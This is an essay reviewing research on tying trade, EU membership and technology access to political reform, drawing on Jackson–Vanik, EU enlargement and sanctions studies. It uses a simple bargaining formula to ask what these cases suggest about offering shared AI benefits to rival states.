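# Tying trade, membership and technology access to political reform: the record from Jackson–Vanik to EU accession, and what it implies for offers of shared AI benefits

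## What it means to tie access to political change

Governments sometimes offer another country trade, technology or membership of an organisation on condition that it first meets stated political demands, such as changing how it treats its own people. Political scientists call this conditionality. The US Congress used it in the Trade Act of 1974, which made ordinary tariffs for communist countries depend on their citizens' right to emigrate. The European Union used it on a far larger scale in the 1990s, when it told the former communist states of Central and Eastern Europe that they would have to be stable democracies before they could join.

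AI raises the same question. Suppose one state, or a group of allied states, had AI systems that designed medicines and ran factories much better than anyone else's, and a rival government badly wanted them. The leading state could sell access, give it away or keep the systems to itself. It could also require political reforms in exchange, such as a free press or elections that the ruling party might lose. Would the rival agree, and would it expect to receive anything once it had reformed? The older bargains over tariffs, membership and computers are the closest available evidence.

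### Offers, punishments and gifts

*Engaging Problem Countries* (O'Sullivan and Haass, 2000) distinguishes two ways of using benefits to influence a hostile government. In conditional engagement, one government offers another an inducement in return for specified changes in behaviour. The paper's example is the 1994 agreement under which North Korea pledged to curb its nuclear weapons programme in exchange for fuel, new power reactors and some diplomatic recognition. In unconditional engagement, the giver asks for no particular act in return. It might pay for legal training or open trade with private firms, in the hope that the trainees and firms will later press for reform. Supporters of this approach may want the same reforms, but the benefits continue even if the reforms never come.

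A conditional offer is harder to distinguish from a sanction. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) defines sanctions as steps that limit or end economic relations with a country to make it change its policies. A sanction in this sense comes with a demand, as a conditional offer does, and a government that turns down an offer also goes without something it wanted.

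In his 1971 article *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, the political scientist David Baldwin defined a reward as something better than the target expected when the attempt to influence it began, and a punishment as something worse. A man who receives a $100 bonus when he was counting on $200 has not been rewarded. "No bonus unless you work hard" is therefore a threat just before the usual bonus day, when the worker expects the money, and an offer just after it.

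The best-known American case, the Jackson-Vanik amendment, is hard to classify by this test. The United States had denied the Soviet Union ordinary tariffs since 1951, so in Washington the chance to regain them looked like a reward. But in October 1972, American and Soviet negotiators had signed a trade agreement that would restore them if Congress approved (Pregelj 2005, *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*). Soviet officials counting on that agreement had reason to see the new condition on emigration as taking something away.

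Expectations also change over time. After ten years of low tariffs, a country has built export industries around them, and a proposal to end them is a threat. A state can even create the expectation it needs by imposing a punishment, so that an offer to lift it counts as a reward. Baldwin compares this to a person who rocks a boat and offers to stop if the other passenger will row. The American measures against Poland in the 1980s took this form.

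Under a conditional offer, unlike a sanction imposed purely as punishment, the recipient knows which acts would bring the benefit and can decide whether they are worth it. Many sanctions lack such terms. O'Sullivan and Haass recommended that any law or order imposing sanctions also list the steps that would end them, which suggests that legislators often left those steps out.

A conditional offer combines a commitment to deliver a benefit if the recipient complies with a commitment to withhold it if the recipient does not. Where the recipient never expected the benefit, Baldwin would call the commitment to withhold an "assurance", though later writers on conditionality mostly call it a threat. Either commitment can fail if the recipient does not believe it.

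### Tariffs, membership and licences

Most-favoured-nation (MFN) status means the ordinary low tariff rates that a country gives most of its trading partners. The Senate Finance Committee's *Clarifying the Designation of Normal Trade Relations* (1997) called the name a misnomer, since the United States then withheld the status from only six countries and gave 150 countries and territories better terms than MFN. Congress replaced the phrase in US law with "normal trade relations" in 1998. So a government that won MFN status from Washington gained only an end to unusually bad treatment, and the value of that depended on how much the country could sell to Americans.

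Communist countries could regain normal trade status in stages. They first needed a trade agreement with the United States, and the president had to either certify that they allowed free emigration or waive that requirement, with the waiver renewable each year. Only an act of Congress could make the status permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2023) listed five former Soviet republics that still held the status only temporarily, more than thirty years after the Soviet Union ended.

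Accession is the process by which a state joins the European Union (EU). The post-communist countries signed an association agreement, waited for it to enter into force, applied for membership and then opened negotiations (Bandelj 2015). Every existing member then has to ratify the accession treaty. The EU can hold a candidate back at each step. Once admitted, the new member gains a vote in EU decisions, access to the EU budget and a place in the single market, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it.

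An export licence is a government's permission to sell a controlled product, or the technical knowledge behind it, to a foreign buyer. Governments control these products mainly for military reasons, and they have included computers, oil-drilling equipment and, more recently, the chips that train AI systems. Officials usually decide on each licence separately, so they can refuse one computer for one Soviet agency without restricting other trade. But their leverage weakens after delivery, because the buyer keeps the machine even if they refuse spare parts and the next order.

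### A ladder of demands

The giver's demands matter at least as much as its offer. They can be ranked by how much they endanger the person who has to agree to them.

The least demanding condition is a policy concession, a limited change that leaves the ruler's hold on power intact. Exit visas are the standard example. To meet the 1974 law's conditions, a country could not deny its citizens the chance to emigrate, put more than a nominal tax on emigration or its paperwork, or charge people for wanting to leave. A government could do all this and still keep its censors, secret police and single-party rule.

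Institutional reform goes further, because it gives someone else the power to decide against the government. The EU, for example, required candidate countries to guarantee the rule of law, which meant having judges whom ministers could not dismiss over an unwelcome verdict. Liberalization, meaning lasting change that exposes a ruler to opposition, begins with such reforms, because an independent court can protect the newspaper or party that eventually brings down a government.

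The most demanding condition is a change that could remove the ruler from power. This usually means competitive elections, but sometimes the condition excludes particular leaders by name. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 allowed the president to begin lifting the embargo on Cuba once a transitional government was in place, but a government that included Fidel or Raúl Castro could not qualify. O'Sullivan and Haass described a change of regime as "something no government will voluntarily agree to" and advised Washington to begin with smaller requests to Castro, such as settling property claims or releasing political prisoners. The sanctions researcher Kimberly Ann Elliott argues that when compliance means losing power, neither sanctions nor offers of money will be enough.

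The same demand can be a larger concession for one government than for another. If the Soviet leadership had allowed free emigration, it would have lost some scientists and suffered a good deal of embarrassment. For East Germany's leaders, the risk was greater, because they had built a wall in 1961 to stop their population from leaving in large numbers. Any account of these bargains therefore has to consider what the ruler stands to gain and risk.

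Demands can also grow beyond the original condition. Pregelj notes that the operative parts of the 1974 law dealt only with emigration, yet members of Congress who opposed renewing China's normal tariff treatment cited religious freedom, forced labour, weapons sales, the trade deficit and the exchange rate. A government in China's position could not easily tell which concession, if any, would satisfy them.

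The table lists the main cases. In the early ones, the United States offered the benefits and mostly asked for limited concessions. The EU both offered and asked for much more.

| Case | Dates | What was on offer | What the giver demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Jackson–Vanik amendment | 1972–1990 | MFN status, US government credits | Free emigration without heavy exit taxes |
| Romania | 1975–1988 | MFN status by yearly waiver | Progress on emigration |
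| China | 1980–2001 | MFN status by yearly waiver | Free emigration; after 1989 many in Congress also wanted wider human rights changes |
| Soviet Union, technology licences | 1978 | Computers and oil equipment | Better treatment of dissidents |
| Poland | 1981–1987 | Staged removal of US sanctions | An end to martial law, release of prisoners, talks with the Solidarity trade union |
| Developing countries, trade preferences | From 1984 | Tariffs below the MFN rate | Labour rights; later, for the EU, human rights too |
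| Central and Eastern Europe | 1993–2007 | EU accession | Democracy, rule of law, minority protection, a market economy |
| Turkey and the Western Balkans | From 1999 | EU accession | The same, with added demands arising from the Balkan wars |
| Hungary and Poland as EU members | From 2021 | EU funds | Independent courts, safeguards against misuse of money |

### Why success is hard to judge

An offer caused a reform only if the government would not have made the reform without it, and nobody can observe what the government would have done without the offer. Czech and Hungarian voters in 1990 wanted courts free of party control whether or not the European Community asked for them. Candidate countries would have done some of what they did on the way to membership anyway, but it is hard to say how much.

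Governments that accept an offer also differ from those that decline it. In *The Politics of EU Eastern Enlargement*, Pluemper, Schneider and Troeger (2006) treat enlargement as two decisions, in which a government chooses whether to apply and the EU then chooses whether to admit it. They argue that a country's level of democracy and the extent of its market reforms together explained who applied. If five of ten countries had already decided to reform, and only those five applied and carried out reforms, conditionality would appear to have worked in every case even though the offer had changed nothing.

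Scholars of treaties have debated the same problem. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether states comply because a treaty obliges them to (constraint) or because of the conditions that led them to sign it (screening). Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both, so evidence of screening does not disprove an effect on behaviour. Spilker (2012) raised the issue for trade agreements with enforceable human rights clauses, because governments foresee the penalties and take them into account before they join. Simmons and Hopkins are right about the logic, but their argument does not establish the size of the effect, which a simple comparison of members with non-members will usually overstate.

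Studies can also err in the opposite direction by missing concessions made in anticipation of sanctions. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) argued that a government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to do so while they are still only a threat. Researchers who count only imposed sanctions are then left with the stubborn cases. The Soviet exit tax shows how this can happen. In August 1972, Moscow began charging emigrants for their education, in some cases the equivalent of tens of thousands of dollars. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik introduced their proposal that October. According to Pregelj, Soviet officials dropped the charge by late 1972, though other accounts say March 1973. The law took effect in January 1975, so a study that began with the law would miss the earliest concession.

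The measured success rate of sanctions depends heavily on how cases are counted. Morgan and colleagues recorded 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005 in which one or more states threatened or imposed sanctions. The success rate is 27% if success means that the target at least partly gave in and cases with unknown outcomes count as failures. It is 56% if negotiated settlements also count as successes and the unknown cases are excluded. Under that broader definition, 45% of the successes came before any state had imposed sanctions. These figures are a poor guide to political reform, however, because nearly half the cases were purely trade disputes, in which no ruler's survival was at stake.

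Threats often work, but the usual explanation for these early successes, foresight by both sides, may be wrong. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, tested a bargaining model in which each side acts on what it expects the other to do. The model implies, for example, that threats should work better when sanctions would cost the sender little, because the target would expect the sender to impose them. They found no support for this or for the model's related predictions.

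The record also overrepresents famous cases. Morgan and colleagues observe that early research focused on prominent sanctions, which had often become prominent because they dragged on without result. Researchers have studied rewards less, and *Identifying Positive Sanctions* (2024) suggests that this may reflect what they find easy to study as much as what governments do. The cases in the table are also famous, so they do not include bargains that both governments kept quiet.

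People also disagree about what such a policy is for. At a 2010 conference described in the Wilson Center's *U.S.-Russian Relations* (2010), the Russian human rights campaigner Ludmila Alexeeva praised the Jackson–Vanik amendment as evidence that American lawmakers cared about more than profit. On that view, the law had value even in years when it persuaded no Soviet official, so emigration figures cannot settle whether it was worthwhile.

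A single case can still be informative if the timing is clear. The strongest evidence would be a government that refuses a specific demand for years, concedes only that point soon after a serious offer, and reverses the concession when the benefit lapses. Exit visas suit this test because they can be counted month by month, while it is much harder to identify the month in which a court became independent.

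## When a ruler gains by accepting the offer

The dominant explanation of when conditional offers work comes from research on the EU's eastward enlargement. *Governance by conditionality* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2004) used case studies of how candidate countries adopted EU rules in many policy areas, and found that an external incentives model explained the results best. In this model, a government meets outside demands when the promised reward is credible and it expects to gain more from the reward than it would lose by complying.

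### The external incentives model

The model treats enlargement as a bargain. The EU sets the conditions and the reward, and the candidate can refuse. If it refuses, the EU usually withholds the reward without punishing it further. *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier 2017) later restated what makes a government more likely to accept.

A government will do more for full EU membership than for an association agreement, and less for a reward that is many years away. The conditions also have to be clear, because a government that does not know what the EU requires may stall, do too little or take the wrong measures.

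The government must believe that the EU will deliver the reward if it complies and withhold it if it does not. Conditions that strengthen one belief tend to weaken the other. The EU can most easily turn away a country that it does not need and that has no other partner, but such a country has good reason to doubt that the EU will ever let it in. As negotiations go on, the EU invests in preparing the candidate and finds it harder to refuse, so its promise becomes more credible and its threat less so. An outside power can also weaken the threat by offering something comparable on easier terms.

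The last part of the model is the adoption cost. A government may expect to lose an election, a coalition partner or power altogether if it complies. It may also face veto players, which are institutions or groups that can block a reform that hurts them. But if voters and opposition parties want the reward more than the government does, they push it to comply. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier at first assumed that a government always loses something by complying, since otherwise it would have reformed unprompted. They later allowed that some governments welcome EU demands as a way to overcome resistance at home.

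In Central and Eastern Europe, rulers' fear of losing power mattered mainly when the EU asked for democratic reforms. It mattered little when the EU asked them to adopt the acquis, its large body of law on subjects such as the single market. Clear instructions mattered more there.

### The bargain as a formula

A short formula captures most of this. It is a simplification, because it treats the government as one ruler who knows the odds and makes a single choice. Let B be the value of the reward to that ruler and C the adoption cost. Let p be the chance of receiving the reward after complying, and q the chance of receiving it, or a substitute, without complying. On average, complying is worth pB − C and refusing is worth qB. The ruler therefore gains by complying if

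(p − q) × B > C

The difference p − q is how much compliance improves the ruler's chance of getting the reward. A credible promise raises p, and a credible threat lowers q. Vague conditions lower p, because a ruler who misreads them can carry out reforms and still not get the reward. Delay makes B worth less. Veto players raise C if the ruler has to give them something in return for their consent. When p and q are equal, even a large reward gives the ruler no reason to comply. When C is zero or negative, the ruler would carry out the reform without any offer.

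For demands that affect the political system, most of C is the danger of losing power, which can be written as r × V, where r is the added risk of losing office and V is what office is worth to the ruler. Both tend to be larger for an autocrat, who may face prison, exile or death if deposed, whereas a defeated prime minister leads the opposition or retires.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an elected government values office at 100 and that freeing the courts from ministers' control adds two percentage points to its risk of losing the next election. Its expected loss from the reform is 0.02 × 100 = 2. An autocrat values office at 500, and holding competitive elections would add 30 points to his risk of losing it, so his expected loss is 0.30 × 500 = 150. Granting exit visas would add only one point, for an expected loss of 0.01 × 500 = 5.

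| Ruler and demand | B | p | q | (p − q) × B | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government, independent courts | 20 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 14 | 2 | Complies |
| Autocrat, competitive elections | 20 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 14 | 150 | Refuses |
| Autocrat, competitive elections, larger reward | 250 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 175 | 150 | Complies |
| The same, with a weaker promise | 250 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 150 | Refuses |
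| The same, with a weaker threat | 250 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 100 | 150 | Refuses |
| Autocrat, exit visas | 20 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 14 | 5 | Complies |

The elected government would still comply if p fell to 0.3, because the offer would be worth 4 and it would lose only 2 by complying. The autocrat needs a reward more than ten times as large before he will hold elections. Even then, he will refuse if he moderately doubts that he would get the reward for complying, or that he would be denied it for refusing. A rival power that offered him a similar reward without conditions would have the same effect as a giver known for rewarding everyone in the end. He would, however, issue exit visas for the original, small reward.

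The formula overstates the value of the offer because it counts the reward in full, although a ruler who falls from power can't enjoy it. If the autocrat collects only when he stays in power, the added risk of 30 points cuts p from 0.8 to 0.56. The reward of 250 is then worth 0.46 × 250 = 115 to him, and he refuses again.

### How the model has held up

In their 2017 paper, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier reviewed research on two groups of countries outside the original setting: the new members after they had joined, and the later candidates in the Western Balkans and Turkey. They found that credibility was the most important condition. The later candidates were also offered full membership, but voters in existing member states had turned against enlargement, some governments planned referendums on it, and others had disputes with particular candidates, all of which lowered p. The later candidates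 also faced heavier demands and higher adoption costs, and they complied less.

The EU's threat was weak against governments that were already members. A member that undermined its courts kept its seat and its vote, and the EU could suspend its rights only if all the other members first agreed that a serious breach had occurred, so q in the formula was close to 1. The model predicts that the EU would fail to stop such a government, as happened in Hungary and Poland in the years the paper covers. It does not explain why the worst cases arose in those two countries.

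Between 2008 and 2015, most of the new members received fewer formal warnings for breaking EU law than most of the old ones, with Poland the main exception. Studies of how officials applied the rules in practice also did not find that the newcomers were generally worse. This contradicts the model, because governments that obeyed EU rules only to gain admission should have grown careless about single-market law once they were in.

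Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2019) admitted two limits of the model in their journal article of the same title. Its conditions are highly abstract and need spelling out for each setting. It also starts from favourable background conditions that it does not specify. The Central European candidates, for instance, had working states, whereas the EU was still trying to help build them in Bosnia and Kosovo.

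The model's abstraction is the more serious problem. After any refusal, an observer can say that the cost must have been too high or the promise too weak, so no outcome could prove the model wrong. A fair test requires estimates of p, q and C made before the government decides, and cases in which the three do not all vary together. Bosnia had a distant reward, powerful opponents of reform and weak institutions all at once, so its failure to reform fits the model, but we cannot tell which of these was decisive.

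A newer test has a similar weakness. *The External Incentives Model Embedded* (2024) covered Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine, using case comparisons and data over time. It found that higher domestic costs of transformation were associated with less democratic development, as the model predicts. But a ruler who has already dismantled his opposition has more to lose from a free election, so part of this association may arise because autocracy raises the costs.

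### Why adversaries trade few rewards

The formula describes only the recipient's decision, but the giver must also find the offer worth making. Baldwin pointed out in 1971 that a promise costs more when it succeeds, while a threat costs more when it fails. A government unsure of its chances will therefore tend to scale down its promises and build up its threats. This works poorly with a ruler whose adoption cost is high, because that ruler needs a large B to accept.

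Baldwin listed further differences as hypotheses for others to test. Rewards should make the recipient more willing to cooperate on other matters, while threats should make it less willing. But a state known for buying off its opponents gives others a reason to become opponents. He mentioned the suggestion, perhaps made in jest, that poor countries had an incentive to keep a communist threat alive to qualify for American aid.

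Promises are scarce between hostile states, although his reasoning also implied that they should be common, because they are unlikely to succeed and a state gives up nothing when its promise is rejected. Drezner (1999), in *The trouble with carrots*, gave two reasons for this scarcity.

One problem is that nobody can enforce the deal. The two sides can rarely deliver at the same moment, so one has to go first and trust the other. Under the 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea received fuel oil and reactor investment years before it had to allow full inspections. By late 1998, the United States had held back some fuel and kept its trade barriers, and North Korea was threatening to restart its weapons programme. Some promises are also hard to check. When the Reagan administration sold arms to Iran to free American hostages in Lebanon, Iranian officials could say that they had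 pressed the kidnappers and been ignored.

The other reason is that a reward may strengthen a future enemy. In the late 1980s, American officials held back from offering Mikhail Gorbachev large-scale aid because they feared that he would spend it on supporting Cuba and Nicaragua, or that a Soviet recovery would revive the Cold War. The recipient, in turn, worries that a concession may give its adversary leverage later. Drezner's example is a demand for liberalization, which could create divisions inside the country for the other side to exploit in the next dispute. He concluded that an adversary will usually try threats first and offer rewards only when threats have failed.

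Drezner tested part of this argument on 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to win concessions by offering aid or threatening to cut it. The United States made offers rather than threats in 59% of its attempts with democracies and 27% of those with other governments. The offers succeeded in 26 of 30 cases with democracies and 25 of 38 with the rest. Drezner stressed the gap, but a success rate of about two-thirds among non-democracies is high, probably because of which offers Washington chose to make. The data concern aid, much of it military, and provide little evidence on whether a hostile autocrat would hold elections in return for payment.

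Drezner's comparison of the two Koreas fits the predicted order. In 1975, the United States discovered that South Korea, its ally, was working towards a nuclear weapon. Washington threatened to withhold export loans and reactor technology, and within months Seoul cancelled its purchase of a reprocessing plant. North Korea resisted similar threats in 1993 and 1994, and Washington then offered it a package worth an estimated $5 billion. Drezner called the comparison a "plausibility probe", and two cases cannot establish a general rule.

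### Whether compliance ends the pressure

A ruler may trust the giver to deliver the reward and still fear what comes next. Political scientists have studied this fear mainly in the context of threats. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that a threat works only if the target believes it can escape punishment by complying. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* states this commitment as "if you comply, I will not harm you." Baldwin's "assurance" is a different commitment, which concerned a target that does not comply.

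Pauly calls this difficulty the assurance dilemma. The steps that make a threat believable also make restraint less believable. A state that has moved warships into position and passed sanctions laws looks ready to use them whatever the target does. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, likewise argue that power makes threats more credible and assurances less so, while a reputation for restraint makes assurances more credible. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found the same tension in the EU's bargaining power.

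The introduction to Pauly's later book, *When Do Threats Work?*, describes how the fear arises. A target often faces several demands backed by the same punishment, so meeting one brings no relief. It may face several opponents, any of whom can keep punishing it. Its concession may also reveal something that invites new demands.

In the 1980s, the United States wanted South Africa to give up nuclear weapons and end apartheid. South Africa's leaders concluded that yielding on the weapons would not lift the sanctions. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues, but Congress passed broad anti-apartheid sanctions. The episode complicates Drezner's claim that divided powers make democracies more reliable partners, because a legislature that can stop a president from breaking a promise can also prevent him from making a credible one.

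Saddam Hussein destroyed Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 war and admitted inspectors, though he never disclosed everything. During the 1990s, his circle came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

Some assurances have also won agreement and then proved false, which makes similar promises harder to believe now. In 2003, American and British officials persuaded Muammar Qaddafi to give up Libya's nuclear programme, partly by showing him privately how much they already knew about it. Eight years later, their air forces helped to overthrow him. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, after the Obama administration separated the nuclear sanctions from disputes over missiles and foreign policy. The next president withdrew from the agreement.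 The American military escalation of 2026 has not secured Iran's compliance, according to *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran*.

Pauly's evidence is strongest where documents show what the target's leaders thought at the time, as in Iraq and South Africa. The Libyan case is weaker because the deal followed the invasion of Iraq, so fear may have influenced Libya's decision more than Pauly allows. In his own account, Iran made a partial concession under military threat in 2003, before anyone had offered it assurances. Assurance seems to matter a great deal for full and lasting compliance, but less for quick concessions made under threat.

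The same doubt can lead a ruler to refuse an offer of rewards. The autocrat in the earlier example would issue exit visas because the offer was worth 14 to him and issuing them meant a loss of only 5. But if he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that this concession will eventually force him into the elections, which would mean a loss of 150, he must add an expected loss of 15. His total expected loss is then 20, more than the offer is worth, so he refuses.

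### Identity and legitimacy

The main objection to this is that governments consider what a country like theirs ought to do as well as what they stand to gain. On this view, Czech and Estonian leaders adopted European rules mainly because they saw their countries as European and the rules as right, and the reward was secondary. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier called one version of this view the social learning model and tested it against their own model.

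Reform driven by conviction should begin before anyone offers a reward and continue when the promise weakens, whereas reform driven by the reward should follow the offer. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that candidates adopted EU rules only selectively before the EU offered membership and much more widely afterwards. Turkey reformed quickly after becoming an official candidate in 1999, then slowed and went backwards as its prospects of membership faded. National identity is unlikely to have changed so fast. However, domestic politics could also explain some of this timing, because the governing party elected in 2002 stood to gain from curbing the old state establishment only at first.

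New members have kept obeying single-market law, which suggests the opposite. *Beyond conditionality* (2008) also found that outside influence had lasted longer in some areas than incentives would predict. Conviction may be part of the reason, but EU courts can still fine members that break market rules. Countries that had built specialised offices to apply EU law before joining also performed better afterwards, so habit and trained staff could produce the same record as conviction.

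Identity also matters in less direct ways. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier have argued elsewhere that the EU made its offer partly because it felt a special responsibility towards Eastern Europe and was committed to its own democratic norms. A giver that has publicly tied an offer to its values finds it awkward to back out, which raises p. In the recipient country, a public that wants to belong to Europe rewards a government for securing membership.

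Pride can also make a condition harder for a ruler to accept. Governments in the Western Balkans resisted conditions that touched on the memory of recent wars more than they resisted technical rules. They still gave way at times, as Croatia did when the EU made the opening of membership talks depend on the arrest of a wanted general. William Perry, the US defense secretary during the North Korean crisis, thought the country was unlikely to yield to sanctions because it needed to nurture its national pride. Giving in publicly to a foreign demand can humiliate a ruler even when the act itself would do him little harm, so he may quietly grant what he would refuse if a foreign parliament wrote it into law.

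## Jackson–Vanik and the Soviet Union

Issuing exit visas is a smaller concession for a dictatorship than holding elections. In spring 1974 the Soviet foreign minister was willing to discuss privately how many exit visas his government might issue, but by January 1975 Moscow had rejected the whole arrangement. Surviving records from Washington and Moscow, including minutes of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, make it easier than in most such cases to see where the bargain broke down.

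### The diploma tax

The Soviet Union began letting Jews leave in larger numbers in March 1971. William Korey's *Jackson-Vanik* (2002) reports that about 13,000 went to Israel that year and 32,000 in 1972. Korey worked for the Jewish organisation B'nai B'rith and took part in the campaign for the amendment, so he had first-hand knowledge of the campaign's meetings and a stake in the amendment's reputation.

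On 3 August 1972, Soviet emigration offices posted the fees that people with higher education would have to pay to leave. A graduate owed between 4,500 and 12,000 roubles, at a time when a young engineer earned 100 to 120 roubles a month, and a research degree added thousands more. The Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a history by one of the "refuseniks", Jews whom the authorities refused to let emigrate, lists these fees. For the family of the scientist Benjamin Levich, they came to more than 100,000 roubles.

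American and Soviet officials were then negotiating the trade agreement they signed in October. In it, the Soviet Union promised to repay $722 million of its wartime debt, and the Nixon administration promised to ask Congress for MFN status. Moscow therefore needed a vote in Congress just as the tax was causing outrage there. Senator Jackson outlined his proposal to Jewish leaders on 26 September, and by early February 1973 a majority of the House of Representatives had agreed to sponsor it.

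The Soviet government first tried to win over American business. It sent senior officials to a manufacturers' conference in Washington, where Georgy Arbatov, one of its main advisers on the United States, warned that the law would revive anti-Semitism in his country. Congress did not change its position, and Moscow made concessions on the tax.

The Politburo discussed the emigration fee on 20 March 1973, five days after Jackson had formally reintroduced his amendment with the support of about three-quarters of the Senate. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, complained that officials were endangering his coming visit to Washington for very little money. In January and February, 393 people had paid a total of about 1.6 million roubles. He also said that Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, had asked the Soviet ambassador for help because Nixon could not get the trade bill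 passed. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, replied that his staff had stopped collecting the fee the day before.

Andropov's report also helps to settle a disagreement about when the tax ended. On orders from November and December 1972, he had let two groups of 600 people leave without paying, but his staff resumed collecting the tax when the law came into effect. Pregelj dates the end of the tax to late 1972 and may have had these exemptions in mind.

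Brezhnev did not propose to repeal the decree. He wanted officials to hear of the change by word of mouth, because some of them "might blurt out that these are tactical steps". The premier, Alexei Kosygin, said they should still hold on to the people they wanted to keep, and Brezhnev agreed that this meant mid-level specialists as well as leading scientists.

These minutes are the best evidence that the threat worked. Brezhnev named Jackson's amendment as a reason for changing course in a private meeting, where he had no American audience to please. But the concession was small. Officials dropped a charge that roughly one emigrant in eight was paying, and they could still refuse anyone a visa.

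### Sixty thousand visas

Jackson welcomed the news but kept pushing for the amendment, arguing that without a law Moscow could return to its old ways. Nixon tried to weaken Jackson's support by inviting fifteen Jewish leaders to the White House in April 1973. After the meeting they issued a statement that did not mention the amendment. More than a hundred Jewish activists in the Soviet Union then signed an appeal urging American Jews to stand by it, and within days the main American organisations publicly backed it.

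Buyon (2018), in *A Cacophony of Voices*, argues that American Jews were too divided to have been the main force behind the law and that Jackson deserves most of the credit. If so, Moscow was dealing with a senator who could hold out even when some of his allies wanted to settle.

In December 1973 the House voted 319 to 80 to deny government credits, as well as MFN status, to communist countries that refused their citizens the right to emigrate. Kissinger, now secretary of state, had to find terms that both the senators and the Soviet leadership could accept. In Korey's account, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a figure of 45,000 emigrants a year, the senators asked for 75,000, and the Americans settled on 60,000. Six days after becoming president in August 1974, Gerald Ford gave the senators his personal guarantee that Moscow was prepared to stop harassing applicants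 and to let many more of them leave.

The agreement consisted of two letters dated 18 October 1974, which the senator's office released as *Letters of Agreement on Trade and Emigration Amendment for Signature* (1974). Kissinger wrote that he had Soviet assurances that officials would not have applicants sacked or demoted, would not obstruct their paperwork and would leave the diploma tax suspended. He gave no number for emigration, writing only that the United States assumed it would rise promptly from the 1973 level and keep rising to match the number of applicants.

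Jackson supplied the number in his reply, saying he would treat 60,000 visas a year as "a minimum standard of initial compliance". He also expected people who had handled state secrets to be free to leave within three years, and he asked for open telephone and postal lines so outsiders could check.

Kissinger had promised only that the president would take Jackson's terms into account, but many press reports presented the 60,000 as a Soviet commitment. On 21 October Ford's press secretary said that the Soviet assurances contained no specific numbers, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Ford Stresses That the USSR Has Not Pledged to Allow a Specific Number of Jews to Emigrate*. The same day, American businessmen passed Jackson a warning that Moscow would have to repudiate the agreement because of the talk of numbers. Sonnenfeldt (1974), in *Message From the Counselor of the Department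 of State*, told Kissinger that Jackson had responded that he would publish a list of 120,000 known applicants.

Five days later, in Moscow, Gromyko handed Kissinger a letter denying that his government had given any assurances. He added that fewer people now wanted to leave, according to JTA's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*. This mattered because Kissinger's wording only required emigration to match applications, so a government could comply by frightening people out of applying. Jackson's fixed minimum prevented this, but it was also the part that was hardest for Moscow to acknowledge.

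Kissinger did not show the letter to the Senate. On 3 December he told the Finance Committee that it would have to take the understanding on faith, because Moscow would repudiate any explicit claim of an agreement. Ten days later the Senate voted 88 to 0 for the clause meant to put the bargain into effect, without knowing that Moscow had already disowned the bargain in writing.

### How the waiver works

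Under the House bill, a country could regain the benefits only by fully complying with the three emigration tests. The president had to report to Congress that the country met them, and again every six months. Almost no communist government could have met the tests in 1974. In return for the assurances, Jackson agreed to add a second way to regain the benefits.

Under this clause, now part of the US Code's *Freedom of emigration in East-West trade*, the president may waive the tests for a country if he tells Congress that he has determined the waiver will substantially promote free emigration, and that he has received assurances that the country's future practices will lead substantially to that goal. The first waivers could last until mid-1976. After that, the president had to recommend an extension each year by early June and give his reasons for every country.

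Congress could cancel an extension of a waiver, at first by a vote of either house. After the Supreme Court ruled against such one-house vetoes, Congress changed the procedure in 1990 to require a resolution that the president can veto. Pregelj found that every attempt to cancel an extension up to 2005 had failed. Even with a waiver, the country needed a trade agreement approved by Congress.

Yearly renewal made the threat to withdraw the benefit more credible, but it also made the benefit harder to rely on. A Soviet ministry could not plan a factory around tariffs that might rise again the following summer. The requirement for assurances caused a more immediate problem, because even if Moscow had quietly issued 60,000 visas, the president could not have rewarded it without telling Congress that he had received the assurances Gromyko denied giving.

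### The cap on credits

The Soviet government wanted loans more than low tariffs. Korey notes that few Soviet manufactured goods were likely to find American buyers soon, whereas credits from the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender that finances American exports, would have paid for equipment.

An amendment by Senator Adlai Stevenson III to a separate bill renewing the bank's powers limited new credits to the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years. Freedman writes in *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* that the amendment also barred credits for developing Soviet oil and gas, and that Stevenson was angry about Moscow's support for the 1973 Arab oil embargo.

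Accounts differ widely on how much the Soviet leaders had expected. Korey reports that they sought more than $1 billion over three years, while Freedman writes, without giving a period, that they had hoped for up to $40 billion. The cap allowed them less than a quarter of the lower figure and less than a hundredth of the higher one. The lower figure may describe a near-term request, and the higher one a long-term hope that included huge gas projects.

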